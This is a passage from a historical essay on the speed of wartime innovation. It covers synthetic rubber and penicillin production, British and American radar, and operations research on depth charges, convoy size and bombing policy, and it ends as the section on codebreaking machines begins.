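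Field even argues that the rubber shortage probably ruled out a successful invasion of France in 1943. This is harder to accept, because Field counts the whole increase in rubber use between 1943 and 1944 as rubber that an invasion required, although some of it probably went to civilians. The Allies were also short of landing craft, as Field acknowledges.

The comparison with Germany is the best evidence for the usual account. In Streb's figures, German output of Buna S took six years to grow from 2,110 tons to its peak of 110,569. The United States exceeded that peak in the first full year of its large programme, though it had the benefit of German chemistry. Field is convincing about the delays before Pearl Harbor and the excessive reliance on oil, but the construction was impressive once the government had committed itself.

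The programme did less for efficiency and invention. The cost of American Buna S fell from 35.5 cents a pound in 1943 to 13.8 cents in 1949, mainly because oil replaced alcohol as a raw material. Streb estimates that if the plants had used oil from the start, the cost would have fallen only from 14.2 cents to 13.8. Because of general inflation, these figures probably understate the real improvement. At IG Farben's first plant, costs fell 36 percent between 1939 and early 1944. Streb argues that IG Farben made larger savings because it sold at fixed prices and could keep what it saved, while the American operators only recovered their costs. That can't be the whole explanation, since American aircraft makers had contracts similar to the rubber operators' and still cut their labour hours steeply.

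Streb adds that under the American patent-sharing rules, firms held back their more advanced inventions. Morris (2017), in *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program*, judges the government's cooperative research effort a failure and concludes that competition would have produced more innovation. After the war, American companies adopted several improvements from IG Farben's laboratories.

### Penicillin from bedpans to tanks

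Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin's effect on bacteria in London in 1928, although *War Production in 1944*, a War Production Board report, describes it as a wartime discovery. In May 1940 Howard Florey's team at Oxford infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning only those four were alive. The difficulty was making enough of the drug. In February 1941 the team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander. He improved for several days, but the penicillin ran out and he died in March.

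The mould grew in a thin mat on the surface of a nutrient broth, so the Oxford team needed hundreds of shallow vessels, including hospital bedpans, to produce tiny amounts of penicillin. British drug companies had little capacity to spare. In July 1941 Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley flew to the United States, where they found help at a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Its scientists were experts in fermentation and already looking for new uses for farm by-products.

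Andrew Moyer fed the penicillin mould milk sugar and corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch making, and raised the yield more than tenfold. Other researchers searched for strains that would grow below the surface of the liquid. They found a usable strain in their own collection and, in 1943, a much better one on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria market.

Growing the mould submerged in broth changed the limit on output from the area of a surface to the volume of a tank. A 7,500-gallon tank holds as much broth as about 110,000 bottles containing a quarter of a litre each. But engineers had to stir the broth and pump sterile air through it constantly, and stray bacteria could ruin the whole batch. Pfizer, which had long made citric acid by fermentation, bought a disused ice factory in Brooklyn in autumn 1943 and opened it in March 1944 with 14 such tanks.

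American penicillin output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945. A milligram of pure penicillin contains about 1,670 units, so the whole output of 1944 amounted to roughly one metric ton. The War Production Board had planned for about 400 billion units a month in 1945, and the industry averaged well over 500 billion. By the usual count, 2.3 million doses were ready for the Normandy landings in June 1944. The plants cost about $30 million, a small fraction of what synthetic rubber cost.

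| | Synthetic tyre rubber (Buna S) | Penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Principle known | 1929, IG Farben's laboratory | 1928, Fleming's observation |
| Working prototype | 1937, first output from a German plant | 1940, Oxford's experiment on mice |
| First operational use | 1939 in Germany, 1942–43 in the US | 1943, military hospitals |
| Use at scale | 1944 in the US | 1944 |
| After 1945 | US government sold its plants in 1955; heavy tyres still needed natural rubber | Became a standard medicine |

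### What money could and could not speed up

In both industries, money did the most to shorten construction. The government could pay for many plants at once, give them priority for steel and pumps, and promise to buy the product. It could also have started the butadiene plants a year earlier, a small risk compared with running out of rubber.

Other steps had to happen in order. Florey needed enough penicillin to test on mice before he could treat a patient, and doctors needed results from patients before the armed forces would rely on it. Fermentation tanks were of little use until someone found a mould that would grow in them. Tyre makers could not fully learn to work with the synthetic rubber Buna S until they had it in quantity, which is one reason unused stocks piled up in 1944.

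Paying for several approaches at once also doesn't guarantee that the most attractive one will work. Many chemists expected to synthesize penicillin instead of growing it from mould, and some companies hesitated to build fermentation plants that might soon be obsolete. Hundreds of British and American chemists worked on the problem during the war without finding a practical method. John Sheehan of MIT finally synthesized penicillin in 1957.

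## Radar from first experiment to air defence

Synthetic rubber and penicillin reached mass production in the middle of the war, but Britain had a working radar network before the war began. In February 1935, British scientists first tested whether radio could detect an aircraft. By September 1939, the Royal Air Force (RAF) had 18 radar stations and a telephone system that linked them to its fighter squadrons. Radar's success in the Battle of Britain in 1940 therefore owed a great deal to four and a half years of peacetime work, though the people who did it feared war.

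A second generation of radar, which used much shorter radio waves, is a better test of wartime speed. It went from a laboratory in Birmingham to large-scale use against submarines in about three years.

### How radar finds an aircraft

A radar transmitter sends out a very short burst of radio waves, called a pulse. If the pulse hits an aircraft, a tiny part of it bounces back to a receiver at the same site. Radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 186,000 miles a second, so the delay gives the distance:

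distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. The echo from an aircraft 100 miles away arrives after about a thousandth of a second.

Direction is harder to measure. The obvious method is to focus the pulses into a narrow beam, like a searchlight, and turn the antenna until the echo is strongest. For an antenna of a given size, the beam's width is proportional to the wavelength, so a narrow beam needs either short waves or a huge antenna.

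The first British stations used waves more than ten metres long. Their fixed masts sent pulses over a wide area, and operators estimated direction and height by comparing the echo at different receiving antennas. A single station's distance reading was usually right to within a mile, but its direction reading could be wrong by 12 degrees, or about ten miles for an aircraft 50 miles away.

### From Daventry to Chain Home

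The physics behind radar was known long before the war. Heinrich Hertz showed in the 1880s that solid objects reflect radio waves, and in 1925 two American scientists used radio pulses to measure the height of a reflecting layer in the upper atmosphere. *Radar*, a 1945 US government report by the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy, describes how researchers in America, Britain, France and Germany independently thought of detecting aircraft with pulses. Two British army researchers built a prototype radar in 1931, but the War Office was not interested.

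Fear of bombers pushed Britain to develop radar. In RAF exercises in 1934, most of the bombers attacking London got through, even though the defenders knew when and where to expect them. The Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under the chemist Henry Tizard, which asked the radio expert Robert Watson-Watt whether a "death ray" could work. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it would need far too much power. But he remembered that Post Office engineers had noticed passing aircraft disturbing their radio signals, and suggested using the effect to detect bombers.

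Hugh Dowding, the RAF officer in charge of research, wanted a demonstration before paying for development. On 26 February 1935 Watson-Watt and Wilkins parked a van in a field near Daventry, within range of a BBC short-wave transmitter, and an RAF bomber flew past four times. On three passes, waves reflected from the bomber visibly changed the signal on their screen. The BBC transmitter sent continuous waves instead of pulses, so the test could not measure distance, but Dowding released £12,300. By June the team had a pulsed set on the Suffolk coast that could track a flying boat 17 miles away. Early in 1936 the range passed 100 miles.

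In December 1935 the Treasury provided £60,000 for five stations to protect the Thames estuary, the start of the Chain Home network. The Air Ministry wanted them by August 1936, but they did not begin full-time operation until 1938. They might have taken even longer if Watson-Watt had not insisted on using commercial radio technology. He was willing to accept the third-best design if the second-best would come too late and the best would never come.

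By the outbreak of war the government had placed radar contracts worth £10 million, according to *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015), a study of radar and the atomic bomb by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. By the summer of 1940 there were 30 Chain Home stations and 31 of a newer type that could detect low-flying aircraft.

### How a radar reading became an order

Dowding and Tizard began working out how to use the radar stations before the stations were ready. In August 1936 they started experiments at Biggin Hill, an airfield south of London, to see how well ground controllers could guide fighters to a bomber if they had radar warning. They expected the work to take a few months, but it took two years.

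In a 1937 exercise with a real radar station, controllers were still struggling to direct their fighters when Dowding heard the bombers pass overhead. The radar had detected them, but the pilots were getting too many reports, some of which contradicted each other. In response the RAF developed a system in which each room had a specific job. By 1940 it worked roughly like this:

1. Radar operators estimated a raid's distance, direction, height and size, and telephoned the figures to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters near London.
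2. Staff in the filter room compared reports from neighbouring stations, threw out the likely errors and combined the rest into a single track for each raid.
3. They passed the track to operations rooms at headquarters, in the groups (which each defended a large region) and in the sectors (smaller areas around a main airfield). Plotters there moved markers across a large map.
4. The group commander decided which squadrons should meet the raid.
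5. A sector controller ordered them to take off, then radioed them a course and height until the pilots could see the enemy.

The radar stations faced out to sea, so once a raid had crossed the coast, volunteers in the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear. Controllers also had to know where their own fighters were. The fighters' radios sent out a regular tone, which ground stations used to locate the aircraft.

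A radar report could reach the sectors in as little as four minutes. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 13 miles in that time. The delay was tolerable with 100 miles of warning but would not have been with 20.

Some of the later improvements needed no new equipment. During exercises in the summer of 1939, scientists noticed that the staff often lost track of a raid when it passed from one section to another, so they recommended giving one officer the sole job of following it.

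Comparison with Germany suggests that this organization mattered more than equipment quality. The Office of the Secretary of Defense rates German radar sets in 1939 as better than almost all British ones. But the German navy kept its early-warning radar secret from the air force until July 1938. The air force then sent radar reports through its ground observers' slow telephone network and had no filter room. On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers heading for Wilhelmshaven, but German fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home.

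This is an imperfect test, because Germany planned to attack and had less reason to build an elaborate defence. Its simpler arrangements could also work. When the British returned to Wilhelmshaven on 18 December, German fighters had enough warning to intercept them, and only 10 of 24 bombers got home.

### The warning at Opana

The US Army in Hawaii is the clearest case of a military that had radar equipment but had not adopted it. Early on 7 December 1941, two soldiers at Opana, on the north coast of Oahu, detected a large group of aircraft near their set's maximum range of about 150 miles. They reported it to the army's information centre about 45 minutes before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, and kept tracking the aircraft until they were 20 miles away.

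The information centre had the same purpose as a British filter room and operations room, but only two people were on duty. The senior one, an officer, had stood only one watch before. No liaison officers were there to identify friendly flights, and the army had not set approach lanes for its aircraft or required them to report their movements. The officer assumed that the echo came from American B-17 bombers due that morning and did not call the fighter wing. A call might not have helped much, because the fighters were not on alert and could not have taken off quickly.

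The Opana set had a longer range than a typical Chain Home station, and American officers had been able to learn about British methods for more than a year. But they lacked trained people and a routine. In September 1941 the US Navy estimated that by the following summer it would need more than 10,000 radar operators and 2,000 maintenance technicians, and it was on course to have fewer than half of them.

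Trained crews were not enough to make radar effective. In the night battles off Guadalcanal in late 1942, the US Navy had better radar than the Japanese but still suffered heavy losses. It concluded that each ship needed one place to bring together reports from radar, lookouts and other ships. The Navy named this place the Combat Information Center in January 1943 and published full instructions for using it six months later.

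### The cavity magnetron

Britain had built its air-defence system for daylight, when a pilot only had to get close enough to see the enemy. In autumn 1940 the Germans switched to night bombing. The RAF had fitted 30 aircraft with experimental radar by the end of September 1939, but the sets were too crude to find bombers in the dark. In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 night sorties for every German aircraft it shot down. That spring the figure fell to 47, because of better airborne sets and a new type of ground radar that let a controller guide one fighter to within a few miles of one bomber.

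Airborne radar still used waves about a metre and a half long, and an aircraft could not carry an antenna large enough to focus them into a narrow beam. Existing devices for making much shorter waves, known as microwaves, gave only about a hundredth of the necessary power. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, two physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved this problem with the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube in which electrons stream past a ring of hollows in a metal block and make radio waves, much as air blown across the neck of a bottle makes a note. Its waves were about ten centimetres long, so an antenna of the same size could produce a beam one-fifteenth as wide.

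Britain did not have the spare factories to make full use of the magnetron. In September 1940 Tizard led a mission to the United States to trade British military secrets for American help, and the mission brought a magnetron with it. American researchers had also lacked a powerful enough source of microwaves. Within about a month, they and the British visitors had agreed on a plan for a central laboratory staffed by civilian scientists.

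The Radiation Laboratory opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 1940 under a deliberately misleading name. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) puts its initial staff at about 20 scientists. By August 1945 it employed nearly 4,000 people, having doubled in size every seven or eight months on average.

The laboratory got its first echoes in January 1941, flew a working set in March and had a prototype that could follow an aircraft automatically by the end of May. But American factories delivered no microwave sets for operational use that year. Few firms knew how to make radar, and those that did were busy with other war work. Hundreds of subcontractors also had to learn new methods. The scientists had expected to hand a working model to a manufacturer and move on to the next design, but manufacturers ended up sending their engineers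 to the laboratory to learn about each device, and the scientists went with it to the factory.

By July 1945 American industry had delivered about $2.7 billion of radar equipment to the army and navy. This total covers all American radar, not only the Radiation Laboratory's designs. Gross and Sampat count more than 100 of those designs, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense counts 150. Older radar technology, which used longer waves, also remained important. American factories built 27,000 of one such set, a lightweight search radar for naval aircraft, more than of any other search radar.

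### Research by contract

The National Defense Research Committee, a new kind of government agency, funded the Radiation Laboratory. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, took President Roosevelt a one-page proposal in June 1940 to put civilian scientists to work on weapons, and Roosevelt approved it at once. A year later the committee became part of a larger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which also covered medicine and organized the clinical testing of penicillin.

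At its first meeting the committee decided to pay universities and companies to do the research rather than build its own laboratories, which Gross and Sampat call a radical move for the time. The government had little experience of buying research, so the committee had to devise a new kind of contract. Each contract stated the problem in general terms, set a date for a final report and left the method to the researchers. Contracts often ran for only six months, with an understanding that good work would continue. The agency could review a proposal within a week and send a letter of intent, so most contractors started weeks or months before they had a signed contract.

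Companies were harder to recruit than universities. The first contracts let the government decide who would own any inventions, and several firms refused to sign. After long negotiations, the committee let most companies keep the patents as long as the government could use the inventions for defence without paying royalties. The committee also paid overheads on top of the direct costs of research.

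Spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $39.6 million in the second and $142.5 million in the third. By 1946 the total was $536 million across more than 2,500 contracts. This was about a fifth of the value of the radar equipment alone that American forces received, so research was cheap compared with production.

People were scarcer than money. By October 1941, before the United States was at war, 78 percent of the country's leading physicists had worked on the agency's research. The agency chose contractors for speed and quality, without trying to spread the work around, and ten states received 90 percent of the spending. It also began sending scientists to the front, because soldiers sometimes misused new equipment in trials or drew the wrong conclusions from the results.

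Gross and Sampat judge the OSRD a success overall, but much of the evidence on how it worked comes from the people who ran it. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that some of those people wanted to influence postwar policy. The speed of the first contracts and the growth of the Radiation Laboratory are easier to verify than claims that the OSRD was well managed.

### Radar against submarines

German submarines, or U-boats, spent much of their time on the surface, especially at night, when they recharged their batteries. British aircraft had carried radar to look for them since 1940, but the early sets missed echoes from anything closer than about three-quarters of a mile because the receiver had to switch off for an instant during each pulse. At night the crew lost the submarine before they could see it. From June 1942 the RAF dealt with this by fitting some aircraft with powerful searchlights.

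The Germans captured one of the radar sets that spring. By the end of the summer many U-boats had receivers that could detect its waves, which gave them time to dive. These receivers could not detect microwaves. An American squadron was already hunting submarines with handmade microwave sets in April 1942, and the RAF began using them in February and March 1943. Between May and July 1943, the Allies sank nearly 100 U-boats, and aircraft sank two-thirds of them.

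German technicians were slow to work out that microwave radar was detecting their submarines. They suspected infrared detectors and had submarines repainted, and the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy dates the end of the confusion to autumn 1944. German engineers had the main clue from the start, because they had recovered a British microwave radar from a bomber shot down over Rotterdam in February 1943.

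The Joint Board gives radar much of the credit for defeating the U-boats. But the Board represented the agencies that had developed radar, and in 1945 it could not have mentioned codebreaking, which was still secret. The Office of the Secretary of Defense credits radar, searchlights, codebreaking and scientific studies of tactics, such as how to protect convoys and set depth charges. This account is more convincing, although microwave radar explains why the submarines suddenly stopped getting a warning.

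### Two generations of radar

| | Chain Home | Microwave radar in aircraft hunting submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Principle known | 1925, distance measured with radio pulses | Early 1930s, weak echoes in American army experiments |
| Working prototype | June 1935, Suffolk coast | March 1941, test flight by the Radiation Laboratory |
| First operational use | 1938, five stations | April 1942, one American squadron |
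| Use at scale | 1939–40 | Spring 1943 |
| After 1945 | Run down, then partly revived until new radars replaced it in the 1950s | Ships and civil aviation adopted microwave radar; magnetrons also went into microwave ovens |

Chain Home took about four years to go from prototype to use at scale, and airborne microwave radar took about two. The war probably explains part of the difference, but the developers of microwave radar could also draw on trained operators, existing procedures and firms that already made radar. They had far more money, too. Britain's prewar radar contracts came to £10 million (less than $50 million at the time), while the United States alone spent about $1 billion on airborne radar.

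## Operations research and the use of scientists in military decisions

In operations research, scientists use data and mathematics to help commanders get more out of the forces and equipment they already have. It began in Britain (where it is called operational research) with the trials that turned radar into an air-defence system. By 1945 hundreds of British and American civilians were advising admirals and air marshals on questions such as how deep a bomb should explode and how large a convoy should be. Of all the wartime cases, this is the closest to officials relying on AI for advice.

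### From radar trials to headquarters

The term "operational research" dates from the air exercises of 1938. According to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), it probably came from A. P. Rowe, a senior official at the radar research station on the Suffolk coast. Rowe used it for the work of a small team studying how radar reports reached the fighter squadrons. The team found that RAF operators with six months' practice read the radar better than the scientists did. A second team sat in operations rooms, watched the controllers and suggested changes, most of which the RAF adopted at once. By the outbreak of war, Dowding had both teams working as a permanent section at Fighter Command's headquarters.

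Patrick Blackett, a physicist and later Nobel laureate who had served as a naval officer in the First World War, took the idea beyond radar. During the night raids of autumn 1940, the general in charge of Britain's anti-aircraft guns made Blackett his scientific adviser. Blackett assembled physicists, mathematicians, physiologists and surveyors, who became known as "Blackett's Circus" and spent many nights at the gun sites. They found that sloping ground and nearby metal huts were distorting the guns' radar readings. Covering the ground around the receivers with wire netting fixed the problem.

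In March 1941 Blackett moved to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping and hunted U-boats. He did not look for specialists in submarines or aircraft, and one recruit recalled in an account on HistoryNet that biologists and physiologists outnumbered physicists eight to three. That September he explained his methods to senior staff at the Admiralty, and the talk led to his appointment there in December, according to the Royal Society's catalogue entry for his notes, *Scientists at the Operational Level*.

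In those notes Blackett argued that numerical thinking could help avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". He gave the example of a weapon, A, that engineers expect to be 50 percent more effective than another, B. In action, A has two successes and B has four. If the engineers are right and both weapons had the same number of chances, A should get 60 percent of the successes on average, but it would still get two or fewer out of six about 18 percent of the time. A commander who dropped A on this evidence could easily be making a mistake.

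The US Navy copied the idea in 1942. On 16 March, Captain W. D. Baker, who ran the Atlantic Fleet's anti-submarine unit, quoted Blackett's notes in a letter asking for five statisticians and five analysts. Baker admired the British work but did not want the navy to rely on conclusions it could not check. The group started in April under Philip Morse, an MIT physicist. By August 1945 it had about 70 scientists and cost about $800,000 a year, according to the Operations Research Group's *ORG Summary Report* (1945). More than a third of its effort went into work at bases and with the fleet.

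The British groups were also small. Coastal Command never had more than about 25 analysts, and Bomber Command had 48 scientific officers and 34 assistants by 1944. In March 1945 the RAF had 200 scientific officers doing this work worldwide.

### How deep should a depth charge explode?

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes underwater, usually at a preset depth. British aircrews usually set the charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet. Up to August 1941, only about 1 percent of British air attacks with depth charges had definitely sunk a U-boat, and another 2.5 percent had probably done so.

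A deep setting for depth charges seemed sensible because a U-boat that saw an aircraft coming would dive. According to HistoryNet, American planners had used the same reasoning to choose 75 feet. They calculated how deep a U-boat would be when the aircraft arrived, based on the average distance at which U-boats spotted aircraft.

E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, saw why this average was misleading. In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. A U-boat that had dived earlier could have turned in any direction, so the crew would probably miss it whatever the depth setting. A depth charge was likely to sink a U-boat only within about 15 to 20 feet. Because crews set their charges for the deeper U-boats, the explosions could barely harm those near the surface, which they had a better chance of hitting. Williams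 estimated that a U-boat on or just below the surface was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer.

*Methods of Operations Research* (Morse and Kimball, 1951) describes aircraft squadrons that had compromised on setting their depth charges to explode at 50 feet. Analysts calculated that a change to 25 feet would at least triple the chance of success. The charges were reset to about 25 feet, and pilots were told to concentrate on U-boats near the surface and not to attack any that had been underwater for more than half a minute. Within a few months, the attacks were more than twice as effective.

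Morse and Kimball present this as a large gain from a new setting, with no substantial change in equipment. The Air Ministry's history suggests that the change was harder to make. In 1941 the British had no fuse that worked at less than 100 feet, and did not get one for 25 feet until July 1942, about a year after Williams's analysis. Aircraft had also begun to receive depth charges with a more powerful explosive that April. The chance of catching a U-boat inside the lethal zone grows with the cube of the zone's radius, so a 20 percent larger radius raises the chance by about 73 percent.

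By 1944 about 40 percent of attacks on visible U-boats were lethal, compared with 2 or 3 percent in 1941. The shallower depth-charge setting probably accounts for a factor of two or three in this roughly fifteenfold improvement. Better explosives, aiming and training must explain much of the rest.

The basic idea was not new either. A December 1939 paper had already pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when aircraft attacked, and Coastal Command's own staff knew that these were the best targets. Williams added an estimate of how much the deep setting reduced the attacks' effectiveness, which made the problem much harder to ignore.

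### Why large convoys were safer

The Admiralty thought about 40 ships was the best size for a convoy and did not allow more than 60. A bigger convoy looked like a bigger target. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* notes that large convoys were also generally slower, because keeping so many ships in formation is difficult.

Blackett's group at the Admiralty compared the losses of smaller and larger convoys in 1941 and 1942. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

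| | Smaller convoys | Larger convoys |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ships | 32 | 54 |
| Share of ships sunk | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Ships sunk per convoy | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Larger convoys lost no more ships than smaller ones, so each ship was much safer in a large convoy. The analysts found several reasons for this. A convoy of 54 ships is not much easier to find in an ocean than one of 32. A U-boat that got past the escorts had time and torpedoes for only a few attacks, and even a small convoy offered more targets than it could attack.

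Escorts could also protect a large convoy more cheaply, because they only had to guard its edge. If the ships keep the same distance from each other, the convoy's area grows in proportion to their number. Its perimeter grows with the square root:

perimeter = constant × √(number of ships)

Doubling a convoy from 40 ships to 80 therefore makes its perimeter only 41 percent longer. The escorts' line grows by an even smaller percentage because they sail some distance outside the convoy. If a circular convoy has a radius of two miles and its escorts sail three miles beyond its edge, doubling the number of ships increases the convoy's radius to 2.8 miles and the radius of the escorts' circle from 5 miles to 5.8, or about 17 percent. Seven escorts can then patrol that circle as densely as six did before.

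American analysts came to a similar conclusion from records of attacks by groups of U-boats. Morse and Kimball report that the number of merchant ships sunk per attack did not depend on the size of the convoy, although the sizes varied about threefold. The average numbers of escorts and U-boats were fairly constant across these sizes, so the larger convoys did not simply have more protection. Two rough rules fitted the data for medium-sized forces:

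merchant ships sunk per attack ∝ U-boats ÷ escorts

U-boats sunk per attack ∝ U-boats × escorts

Merchant ships lost per attack fell in inverse proportion to the number of escorts, while U-boats sunk per attack rose in proportion to it. The number of U-boats sunk for each merchant ship lost therefore grew with the square of the number of escorts. If a navy doubled the size of its convoys without building more escorts, it would have half as many convoys, each with twice as many escorts. Losses per attack would halve, and if the number of attacks also halved, total losses would fall to a quarter. The Germans could partly offset this by sending more U-boats against each convoy.

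The recommendation to use larger convoys could have been disastrous if the analysis had been wrong. Blackett recalled testing his confidence by asking himself whether he would rather send his children across the Atlantic in a large convoy or a small one, and he chose the large one. The Admiralty agreed to larger convoys in the spring of 1943, some months after the study began. By the summer of 1944, a convoy of more than 160 ships had crossed the Atlantic.

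Blackett's group reconsidered the size of convoys without being asked to. A discussion of the history published by the Naval Submarine League quotes Blackett as saying that analysts found most of the really vital problems themselves.

Morse and Kimball say that larger convoys and their stronger escorts made attacks in the North Atlantic unprofitable for the Germans. This probably overstates their effect, because microwave radar, codebreaking and long-range aircraft were also hurting the U-boats by the spring of 1943. It is safer to conclude only that larger convoys reduced losses and required almost no additional equipment.

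### Choosing what to measure

Analysts often made the most difference by changing the question. Early in the war, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on some merchant ships in the Mediterranean, but the gunners shot down the enemy aircraft in only about 4 percent of attacks. The guns were scarce, and officials argued for nearly a year about whether merchant ships should have them. Analysts then compared ships that fired with ships that did not, and found that gunfire made the bombing much less accurate, so the ships that fired were more likely to survive. This settled the argument, since the purpose of the guns was to protect the ships.

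Analysts sometimes recommended against continuing a program. The Allies equipped about 600 merchant ships with nets to catch torpedoes. According to Morse and Kimball, results from 25 of these ships that were attacked with torpedoes suggested that the nets had saved the equivalent of three and a half ships. Fitting the nets had cost about twice the value of the ships and cargoes saved, so the analysts advised against fitting any more.

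In another case, officers were sending three-quarters of their anti-submarine patrols close to the coast, where aircraft found most of the submarines. But aircraft found so many there mainly because they flew there so much. Patrols in the outer zone made about ten times as many sightings per hour. After the navy moved some patrols outwards, the submarines there became more cautious and the advantage fell to about three times. The outer zone was still much more productive, but the change shows how quickly an enemy could reduce the value of good advice.

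### Why commanders listened

Blackett wanted analysts to work in or near operations rooms because the records they needed were too secret to send elsewhere. At headquarters they could also hear which decisions were coming up and ask officers what the records meant. When Fighter Command's section briefly moved to a separate site in 1943, its work soon got worse.

The head of an operations research section could usually go straight to the commander, but had no authority to give orders. Morse and Kimball thought it essential to separate advice from command in this way. The analyst supplied the numbers, and the officer weighed them against things that were hard to count, such as morale and politics. This made the advice less threatening, and the officer remained responsible for the result.

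It also left analysts free to be blunt. Harold Larnder, who led Coastal Command's section in 1943, compared them to a court jester, who could say things that nobody else could. But this freedom applied only inside the command. If a report showed that crews had been using equipment badly, Larnder told his staff to write a different version for outsiders that concealed this. Some of the surviving reports may therefore make the commands look better than they were.

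Perhaps most important, commanders could often see within weeks or months whether the advice was working, even if they did not understand all the mathematics. For patrols in the Bay of Biscay, analysts used monthly sightings, flying hours and estimates of the number of U-boats to calculate how much sea an aircraft effectively searched in an hour. The figure was around 300 square miles in the first half of 1942. It fell to about a fifth of its earlier level once U-boats could detect British radar, and recovered in early 1943 when aircraft switched to microwave radar.

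The analysts were sometimes wrong. In 1941 Coastal Command's section was pessimistic about a new sight for low-level bombing, which turned out to be the only successful one of its kind. Experienced crews sank even more U-boats by judging the moment of release by eye.

### The dispute over bombing

Mistakes in the bombing of Germany were harder to correct. In 1941 Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's personal scientific adviser, ordered a study of photographs from night raids. According to the Air Ministry's history, the study concluded that only about a quarter of the crews that claimed to have attacked their targets had done so. This analysis corrected the RAF's false beliefs about its raids and led to efforts to improve navigation.

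The following March, Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, sent Churchill an estimate of what a much larger bombing campaign could achieve. He assumed, based on British experience, that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would drop about 40 tons before it was lost. If Britain built 10,000 bombers and half their bombs landed on Germany's 58 largest towns, that would be 200,000 tons, enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. The towns had about 22 million inhabitants, a third of the German population.

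Lindemann's arithmetic was correct, but Tizard and Blackett rejected his assumptions. They thought he had overestimated both the number of bombers that would be ready in time and the share of bombs that would hit built-up areas. Tizard estimated that the result was about five times too high, and Blackett said six times. After the photographs of 1941, it was optimistic to assume that half the bombs would hit built-up areas, though Lindemann could reasonably expect navigation to improve, and a town is easier to hit than a factory. Postwar surveys suggested that he had overestimated the total by even more than his critics had said.

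Blackett also proposed using the aircraft to protect Atlantic convoys. He calculated that a long-range bomber would save at least half a dozen merchant ships during its service life if used this way, but would drop less than 100 tons of bombs if used over Berlin.

The critics of Lindemann's estimate lost the argument. The government had already decided in February 1942 to make German cities the main target, so the estimate supported an existing policy. *The area bombing of Germany in World War II* (2017) concludes that misapplied operations research helped justify the campaign, which had limited effect on the German war economy and workers' morale.

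Bomber Command had its own analysts from September 1941, under Basil Dickins. The physicist Freeman Dyson joined them in July 1943, aged 19. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) contrasts Dickins with Blackett, who was a respected scientist with a safe university job and could threaten to resign. Dickins was a civil servant whose career depended on the head of Bomber Command, Arthur Harris. In Dyson's view, Dickins gave Harris information but never seriously questioned the strategy.

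Dyson compared the losses of new and experienced crews and found that experience did not improve a crew's chances of survival. Bomber Command had told crews the opposite, and it never accepted the result. Dyson and his boss, Reuben Smeed, also wanted to remove two gun turrets from each bomber. They believed the change would make the plane 50 miles an hour faster and reduce the crew from seven to five, so fewer men would die when a bomber was lost. Dickins did not press the idea with Harris.

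Dyson also blames himself and the other analysts. German fighters were flying underneath the bombers and shooting upwards, where the crews could not see them. Men who escaped after being shot down often said that they had seen no fighter. Together with the finding about experience, this might have revealed the German method, but the analysts learned of it too late. They rarely visited the squadrons, because Bomber Command did not like civilians wandering around and asking questions.

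These are a junior analyst's recollections more than 60 years later, and nobody tested the proposal to remove the turrets. According to the Air Ministry's more favourable history, Dickins had direct access to Harris at all times and Harris praised the section's work. Both accounts could be largely true. Harris had good reason to value advice on navigation, radar and tactics, because it helped him carry out his strategy. But Dyson says in *Problems in bombing policy and aircraft design*, a recorded interview, that Bomber Command needed someone to say the strategy itself was wrong, and that nobody did.

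The slow and uncertain results made this easier to avoid. Between November 1943 and March 1944, Harris launched 16 major attacks on Berlin and lost 492 bombers. Clouds covered the city for weeks, so reconnaissance aircraft could not photograph the damage. Dyson recalls that Berlin's industrial output kept growing. Even good photographs could not have shown whether German morale was about to collapse.

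### What survived after 1945

| | Operations research |
|---|---|
| Principle known | First World War, scientists advised the Admiralty on fighting U-boats |
| Working prototype | 1936–38, radar trials and air exercises |
| First operational use | 1939, Fighter Command |
| Use at scale | 1943, RAF commands at home and overseas |
| After 1945 | Armed forces kept smaller groups; the methods spread to business and government |

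On 19 August 1945 Admiral Ernest King, the head of the US Navy, proposed keeping Morse's group at about a quarter of its size. The secretary of the navy approved this two days later, and MIT took over the contract. The RAF also kept its sections, with the support of several senior commanders, including Harris.

Other analysts took the methods into civilian life. Smeed studied road traffic and designed systems to coordinate traffic lights. By 1950 several American universities were teaching operations research, and Morse and Kimball expected it to be as useful in industry as in war. But they pointed out that it would be harder in peacetime to attract leading scientists, who would have their own research to return to. The RAF had the same problem. It hoped that scientists would move between universities and the military, but this proved largely impractical, and for some years it depended mainly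 on people who had learned the work during the war.

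## Codebreaking machines and the first electronic computers

Most calculations in operations research were simple enough to do by hand, but breaking German ciphers meant checking far more possibilities than people could. From 1940, the codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house about 50 miles north of London, relied on machines for this. In 1944 they began using an electronic one, Colossus. In the United States, the army was paying for ENIAC, a much larger electronic machine to calculate the paths of shells.

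The war greatly shortened the time it took to build such machines. But outside a few military and research organizations, hardly anyone relied on an electronic computer until the 1950s.

### The bombe

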